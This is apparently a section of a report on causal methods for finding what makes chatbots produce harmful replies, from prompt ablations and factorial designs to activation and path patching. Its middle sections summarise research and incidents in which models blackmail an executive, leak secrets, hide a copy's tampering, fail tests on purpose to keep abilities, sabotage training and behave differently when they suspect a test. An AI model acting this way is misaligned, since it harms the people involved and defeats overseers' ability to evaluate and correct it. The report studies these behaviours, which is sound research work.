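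The size of an interaction also depends on the scale on which it is measured. The tone instruction alone multiplies the old rate by 3.4, and the retrieval software alone multiplies it by 1.9. If the two effects multiplied, the update would produce 89 harmful replies per 1,000. It produces 132, so the interaction on this scale accounts for only 43 of them.

The engineers get larger effects if they start from the updated version. Removing the tone instruction prevents 106 harmful replies per 1,000, or 90% of the increase, and removing the new retrieval software prevents 84, or 71%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because removing either change also removes the whole interaction, so the sum counts its 72 replies per 1,000 twice. Each percentage correctly measures how much of the increase the company would prevent by undoing that change alone.

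*Generalized Interpretation and Identification of Separable Effects in Competing Event Settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2020) avoids this confusion by defining each component's effect with the other component held at a stated setting. The total is then the sum of two such effects. If the company adds the tone instruction first, the instruction contributes 34 and the retrieval software contributes 84. If the company adds the retrieval software first, the software contributes 12 and the instruction contributes 106.

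The natural direct and indirect effects calculated earlier, 34 and 84, correspond to adding the tone first, which assigns the entire interaction to the route through hostile posts. Robins and colleagues also give the opposite decomposition, which assigns it to the direct route. Hostile posts account for 71% of the increase under the first decomposition and 10% under the second.

The *Shapley value* averages over the two orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. For the chatbot it gives:

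tone instruction: (34 + 106) / 2 = 70

retrieval software: (12 + 84) / 2 = 48

Each change gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, so the shares add up to 118. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements, including that the shares add up to the total and that players who contribute equally to every group receive equal shares. Neither change can produce the interaction without the other, so the rule splits it equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is right. Someone could instead divide the interaction of 72 in proportion to the separate effects, which would make the shares 87 and 31.

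Shapley values also depend on how the engineers list the changes. Suppose the retrieval change consists of a new search index and a new ranking rule, and neither has any effect without the other. If the engineers list them separately, the interaction is split equally among three changes instead of two, and the tone instruction's value falls from 70 to 58 even though the chatbot is the same.

A company deciding which change to undo should therefore use the reductions of 106 and 84 rather than the Shapley values. Removing the tone instruction would leave 26 harmful replies per 1,000, whereas subtracting its Shapley value from 132 gives 62, which is not the rate for any version. Shapley values make more sense when the shares have to add up to the total, for example when two teams must divide the cost of compensating users.

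### Whether one reply would have been harmless

A user who received a harmful reply might ask whether it would have been harmless without the new tone instruction. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that such questions need different tools from questions about what an intervention will do. They describe a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose, 80 mg, and decided that the two women chosen as test cases had not shown that Lipitor caused their diabetes.

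Courts sometimes call this the "but for" test. The probability that a cause passes it is the probability of necessity, which came up earlier for a single prompt.

The trial cannot measure this probability, but it does provide a lower limit. Out of 1,000 requests, 132 lead to harmful replies under the update, and 26 would do so without the new tone instruction. Even if all 26 are among the 132, the other 106 replies would have been harmless. For the tone instruction, the probability of necessity is therefore at least

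(132 − 26) / 132 = 1 − 26/132 ≈ 0.80

For the retrieval software it is at least 1 − 48/132, or about 0.64. The upper limit is 1 for both, because the 26 or 48 harmful replies could all come from requests that the update answers harmlessly.

In general, the lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the cause divided by the risk without it. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), courts have often required a ratio above 2, which guarantees a probability above one half. The ratios here are 5.1 and 2.75, so by this standard each change probably caused any given harmful reply. A ratio below 2 would not rule out a change as the probable cause, since the true probability may be well above the lower limit.

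These limits assume that nothing confounds the comparison, which random assignment ensures, and that the reply is typical of the traffic behind the rates. An investigator who knows more about the reply can compare it with more similar traffic. The tone instruction does not affect which posts appear, so if the prompt contained a hostile post, the investigator can look only at prompts with one. The lower limit for the tone is then 1 − 5/30, or 0.83. For a harmful reply without a hostile post, the lower limit is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50.

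Tian and Pearl show that the lower limit is the exact probability if the cause never prevents the outcome. That condition is implausible for a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, because it may by chance write a harmless reply under the new tone and a harmful one under the old. With fresh random draws, as Beckers proposes, the lower limit still holds, but the true probability will usually be higher.

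Dawid and Musio report that data on a mediator that carries the whole effect can reduce the upper limit while leaving the lower one unchanged. Under the new tone, hostile posts carry the whole effect of the retrieval software, and data on them reduce the software's upper limit from 1 to 0.92. However, this calculation requires a form of the cross-world independence that Robins and Richardson are unwilling to assume.

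An investigator also has to decide what would have stayed the same in the imagined alternative. Dawid and Musio call this "a matter of imagination rather than science". Their example is the American states that sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had published what they knew about the dangers, more people would have quit and lived longer, and their healthcare might have cost more. The lawsuits make sense only if we imagine people who were healthier but lived just as long. Similarly, suppose a chatbot's new tone made its first reply rude, the user sent an angry message back, and the chatbot answered that message harmfully. The investigator has to decide whether the user would still have sent the angry message without the new tone.

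The lower limits for the two changes add up to 1.44. The sum can exceed 1 because a single reply can depend on both changes, just as a fire can depend on both a match and dry wood. At least 106 + 84 − 132 = 58 of the 132 harmful replies would have been harmless if either change alone had been removed. For those replies, both changes are causes under the "but for" test, which gives no way to divide responsibility between them.

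A cause can be necessary for most of the harm and still rarely be enough to produce it. Tian and Pearl define the *probability of sufficiency* as the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. Adding the new tone instruction to the old version would turn between 3.4% and 4.9% of its harmless replies into harmful ones, yet the instruction was necessary for at least 80% of the updated version's harmful replies. Someone who says that it "drove" the harm could mean that it was necessary or that it was sufficient.

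### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose a chatbot's system instructions include "Agree with the user wherever you can" and, much further down, "Never contradict the user". The chatbot produces 10 harmful replies per 1,000 with both lines, 10 with only one of them, and 2 with neither (the figures are invented). An engineer who deletes each line separately, leaving the other in place, will find no improvement and may conclude that both lines are harmless.

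This is *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time. Either rock would have shattered it, so neither throw passes the "but for" test. Here, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 0 for each instruction and 0.8 for the pair. The interaction is −8 per 1,000, and each instruction's Shapley value is 4.

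Mueller recommends both adding a suspected cause where it is absent and removing it where it is present. Adding either line to a prompt with neither would raise the rate from 2 to 10 and expose the problem. Removal is still necessary because adding one change at a time can miss harm that requires two together.

Both tests miss some arrangements. If harm occurs when lines 1 and 2 are both present, or when lines 3 and 4 are, then removing any one line from the full prompt leaves a harmful pair in place, and adding any one line to an empty prompt causes no harm. Mueller acknowledges that only testing every combination is guaranteed to find every cause, and that this is impractical for a neural network because it has so many parts. As a compromise, he suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components by adding the most influential one at each step. In the four-line example, this search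 would have no basis for choosing the first line, because no line has an effect on its own.

In another version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. But a four-arm trial would give the same results as before, because the bottle still breaks unless neither child throws, so an investigator would have to record which rock hit it. Dawid and Musio think that the theory of competing causes is not yet mature, and they point out that Joseph Halpern, who wrote a book on defining actual causes, admits that he did not reach a fully satisfying answer. An engineer can fix the chatbot without settling the matter, since the four rates already show that both lines must be removed.

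### How many arms?

If each of p components can be on or off, there are 2^p combinations. Robins and colleagues would need eight arms to test the division of a cigarette into tar, nicotine and everything else. An update with ten changes would need 1,024 arms.

Statisticians call a trial of every combination a *factorial design*. It needs fewer replies than the number of arms suggests, because each reply helps to estimate the effect of every component. In a trial of four changes with 250 replies in each of its 16 arms, the company can estimate the average effect of any one change by comparing the 2,000 replies from versions with that change to the 2,000 from versions without it. The rate for any particular combination is still estimated from only 250 replies.

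A *fractional* design runs only some of the arms and assumes that certain interactions are zero. This can go badly wrong. Suppose the forum chatbot's update also changed how the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and that this has no effect on harm. To save effort, the company runs four of the eight versions:

| Changes included | Harmful replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tone only | 48 |
| Retrieval only | 26 |
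| Memory only | 14 |
| All three | 132 |

Versions with the memory change average (14 + 132) / 2 = 73 harmful replies per 1,000, and versions without it average (48 + 26) / 2 = 37. The memory change therefore appears to add 36 harmful replies per 1,000, although it does nothing. In these four versions, it is present only when the tone and retrieval changes are both present or both absent, so its apparent effect is half of the interaction between those two changes.

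Running a larger fraction of the combinations is safer. For ten changes, a standard design with 128 arms can estimate every average effect and all 45 interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more changes are negligible. A company that trusts its edge-expanded graph can run even fewer arms, because it can calculate the results of all the others from two and run only a few of those to check.

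The fractional design assumes that high-order interactions are small, and overdetermination violates that assumption. If any one of three instructions is enough to cause the harm, the three-way interaction is as large as the entire effect. A company that suspects several instructions are each enough to cause the harm should start by deleting them all at once. If the harm disappears, the company can restore them one at a time to find out which are safe to keep.

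## Prompt features: changing one instruction or detail at a time

The prompt suits the method better than any other part of a chatbot because it is easy to change. An investigator can delete three suspect instructions and restore them one by one with a few edits to a text file. Anyone who can run the model can write the missing version of a prompt and count the harmful replies, without the assumptions needed to predict the effects of a nicotine-free cigarette. A model with fixed weights and no memory of other conversations starts every run in the same state, so if the investigator sends the same request with each version of the prompt, the runs differ only in the prompt and the random draws.

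### Grok's old instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, wrote antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code Grok relied on had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours.

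xAI said that its staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. They singled out three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The second line closely resembles the tone instruction in the invented forum chatbot.

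A different instruction may also have contributed. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the outburst to that change. With the old lines as one component and this instruction as the other, the reported dates fill three of the four arms:

| | Without the old lines | With the old lines |
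|---|---|---|
| Without the "politically incorrect" instruction | Before about 6 July | No report |
| With the "politically incorrect" instruction | From about 6 July until late on 7 July | The next 16 hours |

The worst replies came after the old lines returned, which suggests that those lines were responsible. But the timing fits equally well with an interaction in which the old lines were harmful only alongside the newer instruction. The recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because xAI removed the old code and also temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed such answers, but by then it had rebuilt the surrounding system.

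xAI could separate the effects of the old lines and the newer instruction by running all four combinations, including the prompt with neither, on the same saved threads. The version with only the old lines would show whether the newer instruction was necessary. Testing each of the three old lines separately would take 16 versions. Half the threads should contain no extremist posts, because xAI blames the old lines for making Grok echo such posts, while Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

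xAI may have run many of these arms, but its statement contains no rates. It also leaves out how many threads the staff tested and whether the "politically incorrect" instruction was in place at the time. The ablations are probably good evidence that the three lines mattered, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed or whether the lines would have been harmful without the newer instruction.

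Outsiders can run some of the missing experimental arms. The New York Times gave Grok the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asked it 41 political questions under each. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The test measured political slant, not antisemitism, and the prompts differed in several lines at once. But the reporters did recreate older versions of the chatbot, which medical researchers can't do with human subjects.

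### Reading the reasoning, then editing the prompt

Knowing which text matters does not always explain why a model misbehaved. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a company whose coding agent has put a bug in the software that monitors the agent. It may have been scheming or made a mistake, and the remedies are very different. The researchers call the attempt to find out which it was "model incrimination" or "model forensics".

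In their protocol, investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible explanations. They then edit the prompt or the files the model will find, choosing edits for which the explanations predict different results. The conference version, *Model Incrimination*, applies this protocol to six simulated tasks.

In one task, the model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files it finds a legal review showing that the main client uses the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model revealed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Singh and colleagues then changed one detail at a time:

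| Edit | Runs in which the model revealed the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with harmless content | 0% |
| Make the system track vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Remove a sentence saying that people rarely check the logs | 51% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |

Removing the ethical content has the largest effect of the partial edits, but the last row understates the effect of the move to Sweden. After Singh and colleagues had removed the ethical and legal concerns and a sign that the company was misleading investors, the move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country made little difference while the model had stronger reasons to speak up, so an investigator who tested only single edits would probably have dismissed the country as unimportant.

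Whether the model reveals the surveillance also depends on who receives the email. It did so in 88% of emails to the board, but only 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was partly protecting recipients who had money at stake, since concern about human rights alone would not produce this pattern.

In another task, DeepSeek R1 finds a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had made a maths test too easy, to stop people from using the model in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4%.

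Singh and colleagues conclude that R1 was motivated by consistency with its earlier self rather than by greater trust in a copy of itself, because its reasoning expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). The edit also replaced an AI author with a human one, which could matter for other reasons. Other models' rates fell by half at most, so a general reaction to the new author cannot easily explain R1's sixfold drop. However, R1 may differ from those models in some way other than a motive to be consistent.

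A third result is more contested. R1 deliberately failed a maths test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its abilities. Its reasoning often showed confusion about what the user wanted, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. Prompt edits that clarified what the user wanted reduced the rate to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

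Singh and colleagues attribute nearly all of this behaviour to confusion, but they are less sure about o3 because they could not see its full reasoning. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* thinks this explanation is wrong for o3 and warns against generalising from one model to another. The edits reduced the behaviour to zero, but may have done so by changing more than o3's understanding of the request.

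### Thousands of small investigations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such edits. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model looks through the replies for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. An independent judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

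One case concerns a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the misleading names were almost certainly responsible.

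Other cases are closer to the harms in this report. In one, a model helped to secretly bypass a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to a system-prompt line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, changing "I'm hooked on being accepted" to "I love being accepted" stopped a model from turning a comedy into a story of psychological decline.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations probably omit causes or are partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between. A model applies three further filters to remove cases with no coherent cause, edits that changed several things at once and results that were not reproducible.

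With 30 replies in each arm, chance can move the measured difference by about 13 points (one standard error). A change of 50 points is very unlikely to be noise, but a finding of "no change" is weaker evidence, because an edit that truly lowered a rate from 50% to 25% would have about a one in five chance of showing a drop of 15 points or less.

The same design would rarely detect the difference between a harm rate of 2 replies per 1,000 and one of 10 per 1,000, since 30 replies would usually contain no harmful ones. An investigator would need about 1,500 correctly labelled replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. CHIVE works because it looks for prompts on which the behaviour is common. A company could do the same by starting from the prompts that led to harmful replies, but the rates it measured would then apply only to those prompts.

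Running an edit is also more reliable than inferring its effect. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal values, and none helped it predict the results of the edits better than it could from the conversation alone.

### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) uses something close to a factorial design. The researchers had 16 models manage a fictional company's email. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a rival company asks it for secret blueprints. The researchers varied whether there was a plan to replace the model that day and whether the goal in its instructions conflicted with the company's new direction. They tested each of these possible motives alone, both together, and neither.

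The table gives the published rates for five of the models, from 100 runs each:

| | Both motives: blackmail | Threat only: blackmail | Goal conflict only: espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the prompt gave neither motive, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one of the 16 leaked a document, in a single run. Anthropic concludes that either motive can be enough to cause harm. This is true of Claude Opus 4, but the threat alone never led GPT-4.1 to blackmail.

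The last column cannot supply the missing condition, a goal conflict without a threat, because it measures a different harm. The interaction for GPT-4.1 is 80 − g, where g is the percentage of runs in which the model would blackmail under that condition. If g is 0, blackmail requires both motives, whereas if g is 80, the threat adds nothing. For Claude Opus 4 the interaction is 10 − g, so it would be strongly negative if the goal conflict alone almost always led to blackmail. The charts in Anthropic's main report do not give g for either model.

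Anyone with access to the models can run that arm. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a version of the test in a public collection, has separate settings for the goal and the threat. Its maintainers repeated six of Anthropic's conditions with 10 runs each. In one condition, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in all 10 runs, compared with 57% of runs originally. If the true rate were still 57%, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 250. The grading model had changed, which is one possible reason for the difference, so anyone who runs a missing arm should also repeat the published ones.

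Changing the two motives also changed other details of the prompt. To remove the threat, Anthropic deleted it and added emails promising that the model would stay. When both motives were present, the replacement model had the opposite goals to the old model, whereas with the threat alone it had the same goals. The blackmail with both motives may therefore depend on the replacement's goals. A further arm, with a goal conflict and a replacement that shares the old model's goal, would help to separate this effect from that of the threat itself.

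The rest of the prompt may matter too. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt, apparently about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. That line would be a third component, and its effect could differ between the four conditions.

These rates describe models from 2025. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models under five sets of instructions and found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely fixed the problem in their latest models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests but found new failures in other simulations, such as a model secretly sabotaging a training run.

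### What else an edit changes

Each of these experiments changed the wording of a prompt, which rarely changes only one thing. Deleting a line, for example, shortens the prompt and may also alter its tone, give the remaining lines more weight, or change what the model infers about its situation.

Singh and colleagues used a task where the model has to guess a secret number but can cheat by reading a file. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt presented the task as a serious assessment, and in 56.5% when it presented the task as a casual game. The effect of the assessment alone may be larger than this difference of about 20 points, because the casual version also led the model to treat the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating.

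An edit can also do less than intended. In the maths test that R1 failed on purpose, Singh and colleagues added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still failed deliberately in 34.9% of runs, often after acknowledging the sentence and finding a reason to disregard it. The researchers would have overestimated the role of self-preservation if they had assumed that the added sentence removed the confusion.

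The model's suspicion that it is being tested is especially hard to hold fixed. Anthropic added a notice asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it judged the situation real and 6.5% of the time when it judged it a test. It expressed no view in 13.8% of runs, so the overall rate must have been between 16% and 30%. The rate had been at least 86% without the notice, so the notice changed the behaviour of the model whose suspicion it was meant to measure.

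The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% may not be caused by suspicion either. The researchers randomised the prompt, not the model's conclusion about whether the situation was real, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing smokers and quitters with equal blood pressure. The model might be more likely to write that the situation is real when its reasoning is already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

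The evidence on suspicion is much less clear in the sabotage simulation. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged training in 7 of the 12 simulation runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to tell whether suspicion increased sabotage, reduced it or made no difference.

For the investor email, Singh and colleagues leave out runs in which a model mentions a test, but this can itself introduce bias. If an edit makes the model more suspicious, the remaining runs will no longer be comparable with those from the original prompt. The bias is probably small in their experiment, where models mentioned a test in fewer than 10% of runs, but it could be serious in Anthropic's, where the model called the situation a test in 64.8% of runs.

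### Treating a text as a cause

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they study how wording affects readers. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a feature such as optimism. The *natural effect* includes whatever usually accompanies the feature, such as positive emotion, while the *isolated effect* is due to optimism alone. (The natural effect of a text feature is unrelated to Pearl's natural direct effect.)

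Suppose a company has thousands of prompts written by its customers. Half of them contain "Agree with the user", and 90% of those also contain "Be warm", compared with 10% of the rest. The harmful replies per 1,000 are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Without "Be warm" | With "Be warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "Agree with the user" | 2 | 3 |
| With "Agree with the user" | 6 | 10 |

Prompts with the agreement line produce 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 harmful replies per 1,000, and the others produce 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The natural effect is the difference, 7.5. To get the isolated effect, the company compares prompts that differ only in the agreement line and then averages over the rest of the text:

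isolated effect = E[Y(1, R) − Y(0, R)]

Here R is everything in the prompt except the agreement line, which is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Half of the prompts contain "Be warm", so the isolated effect is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. It would be 7 if every prompt contained "Be warm" and 4 if none did, so the effect depends on which prompts the company averages over.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the isolated effect as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text. Investigators have to approximate the rest of the text because nobody can list everything in it that might matter, and the estimate can be wrong if they omit something important. The paper recommends checking how sensitive the result is to such omissions.

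Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, state what has to be true for a feature to have an effect of its own. Their example is an experiment in which voters rate biographies of politicians, and the feature is military service. Biographies that mention it may also differ in education, family and length. Their *separability* assumption has three parts:

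- The reader's response depends on the text only through the feature, T, and the other relevant features, U.
- T is not fully determined by U. Biographies with the same education, family details and length must be able to differ in military service.
- U does not change as a function of T. Adding military service must not automatically alter the other relevant features.

The assumption implies *overlap*, which means that for any combination of the other features, texts with and without the feature are both possible:

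0 < P(T = 1 | U = u) < 1

Anthropic's conditions show how this can fail. A replacement with opposite goals appears only when both motives are present, so the combination of motives determines what kind of replacement the email describes. No analysis of these runs can separate the effect of the replacement's goals from the effect of that combination. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the same requirement to images and links it to "disentanglement", the aim in machine learning of representing different features separately.

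Imai and Nakamura point out that a language model asked to write the texts has learned which ideas occur together, so telling it to add military service may still change other things in the text. CHIVE has the same weakness because an AI agent designs its edits, which is one reason it filters out edits that change several things.

Imai and Nakamura suggest estimating how well the other features predict the one under study. Texts for which the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 have no good comparison. The third part of the assumption is hard to verify statistically. One practical approach is to have a person or a model change only the feature under study.

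Investigators of chatbots have an advantage here because they can write combinations of prompt features that customers never wrote. They can replace a suspect line with a neutral one of similar length, so that a change in prompt length does not affect the result. They can also reword the suspect line in several ways, so that the result does not depend on one phrase. Singh and colleagues recommend testing each explanation with several different edits and reading the model's reasoning to check whether each edit worked as intended.

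Unlike length or tone, suspicion of being tested is a mediator, because the text may cause it but does not contain it. If a threat of replacement makes a scenario look like a test, the resulting change in behaviour is part of the threat's total effect. To find the threat's effect apart from suspicion, an investigator could vary the threat and the signs of a test separately. This requires wording that changes how much the scenario looks like a test without affecting the reply in any other way, and such wording may not exist.

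An engineer deciding whether to delete a line from a prompt can run the prompt with and without it. This measures the effect of deleting the line, including any change in tone or suspicion, and does not require separability. Separability matters when the engineer wants to say that deference caused the harm, or to predict what a differently worded line would do. Writing the new line and testing it is often easier than predicting its effect.

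## Parts of the network: patching activations and paths

An investigator who has a model's weights can also leave the prompt unchanged and overwrite some of the numbers that the network computes from it. In *activation patching*, the investigator runs the model on two prompts and copies the output of one part, such as an attention head, from one run into the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one part's output with its output from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

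### Patching as an expanded graph

The treatment A here is the prompt. Call the first prompt a and the second a′. M is the output of the chosen part, and Y is a measure of the model's answer, such as the probability of "Paris". Patching splits A into N, the prompt from which the program computes the chosen part, and O, the prompt from which it computes everything else:

prompt (A) ⇒ N → chosen part (M) → answer (Y)

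prompt (A) ⇒ O → rest of the network → answer (Y)

In ordinary use N and O are always equal, like nicotine and the rest of the cigarette in the old trial. Two prompts give four arms, and the investigator can run all of them:

| | Rest of the network computed from a′ | Rest of the network computed from a |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen part computed from a′ | Ordinary run: Y(a′) | Patched run: Y(a, M(a′)) |
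| Chosen part computed from a | Patched run: Y(a′, M(a)) | Ordinary run: Y(a) |

In the cigarette example, the no-direct-effect conditions were claims about the human body, but here the program enforces them. The program carries over only the saved output from the other run, so N can affect the answer only through M. O cannot change M, because the program overwrites M. Both conditions hold for every pair of prompts, not only on average, so the natural and separable effects are the same.

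Patching also removes the usual objection to natural effects, which is that calculating Y(a, M(a′)) for patients requires the untestable assumption of cross-world independence. A network's weights stay the same between runs, so an investigator can compute M(a′) in one run and Y(a, M(a′)) directly in another. If Y is a sampled reply instead of a probability, the investigator also has to replay the random draws or compare rates.

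It is harder to say whether Y(a, M(a′)) describes anything that could happen in a deployed chatbot, or any change a developer could make. A factory could sell nicotine-free cigarettes, but nobody would release a chatbot in which one attention head processes a question about the Eiffel Tower while the others process one about the Colosseum. A developer could release a model with that head switched off, or with its output fixed at an average value. Either change gives M the same value for every prompt, so its effect is a controlled effect, which may be much larger or smaller than the effect of patching. A developer who plans to switch a head off should therefore test the model with it off.

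### Giving each route its own copy

Patching a head changes the input to every later part of the network, because each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which all later layers read. To test a single route, the investigator has to send one value of the head's output to one later part and a different value to the others. A variable in this position in a medical study is called a recanting witness and prevents the investigator from calculating the route's effect, but a programmer can copy the head's output and set each copy separately.

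Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turn this into a general method. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁. From the input x it computes s = f₀(x) + x, and its output is f₁(s) + s. An operation they call Treeify gives each part that uses s its own copy of s, and then gives each use of x its own copy of x:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

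Each of the four routes to the output has its own copy of the input. If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only x₃ tests the route through f₀ and then f₁ without affecting the other three.

Treeify therefore lets an investigator set the arrows of the diagram separately, whereas the edge-expanded graph has a component only for each arrow that leaves the treatment. Two arrows leave x here, one to f₀ and one to s, so that graph would have two components instead of four. With the extra copies, an investigator can compute the kind of natural effect that no version of the forum chatbot could produce once the update changed the second search.

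Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test an existing explanation of *induction*, a model's tendency to repeat sequences that appeared earlier in a text. When "N" appears again in a text that has mentioned Nathan, for example, the model predicts "athan". According to this explanation, a head in the first layer labels each word fragment with the fragment before it. A head in the second layer then finds a label that matches the current fragment and copies the fragment that carries it.

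They studied a small model with two layers of eight heads, in which two second-layer heads performed induction. They kept the routes into these two heads that the explanation named, fed unrelated text into the rest, and measured how much the model's prediction accuracy changed. A score of 100% means that the accuracy never changed, and 0% means that the explanation did no better than treating both induction heads as irrelevant. The original explanation scored 28%. A revised version, which mainly added routes through other first-layer heads, scored 49%, and they then revised it again. The original explanation was plausible and named real parts of the network, but it left out most of what those parts were doing.

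### Why the two directions of patching disagree

An investigator can patch in either direction. *Denoising* starts from a "corrupted" prompt, a′, and restores one part to its value on the "clean" prompt, a. *Noising* starts from the clean prompt and corrupts one part:

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Noising is now the usual way to rank the parts of a network by importance. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction:

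noising − denoising = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

This is the same sum that gave the interaction for the forum chatbot, where removing the new retrieval software from the update had a much larger effect than adding it to the old version. (In the terms used earlier, noising gives the natural indirect effect. Pearl gave that name to the quantity that denoising measures, which Robins and Greenland called the pure indirect effect.)

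Suppose that in the two-layer network f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12, and the corrupted output is 0. Corrupting only x₃ lowers the output from 12 to 4, an effect of 8. Restoring only x₃ raises it from 0 to 4, an effect of 4. The interaction arises because f₁ squares a sum, so the contribution of f₀ changes the output more when the other term in the sum is 1 than when it is 0.

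Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

interaction = δ_M × H × δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the part's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the part, and H is the average curvature (the second derivative) of the later calculation. In the example, these are 2, 1 and 2, which gives 4. In a real network, δ_M and δ_B are lists of numbers and H is a matrix. The interaction is zero if the later calculation is linear, and small if the two prompts are nearly the same.

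The experiments fit this pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts. On the same two tasks, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. In these larger models, an investigator who patched in one direction would get a list of important heads almost unrelated to the list from the other direction.

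#### One head and its backups

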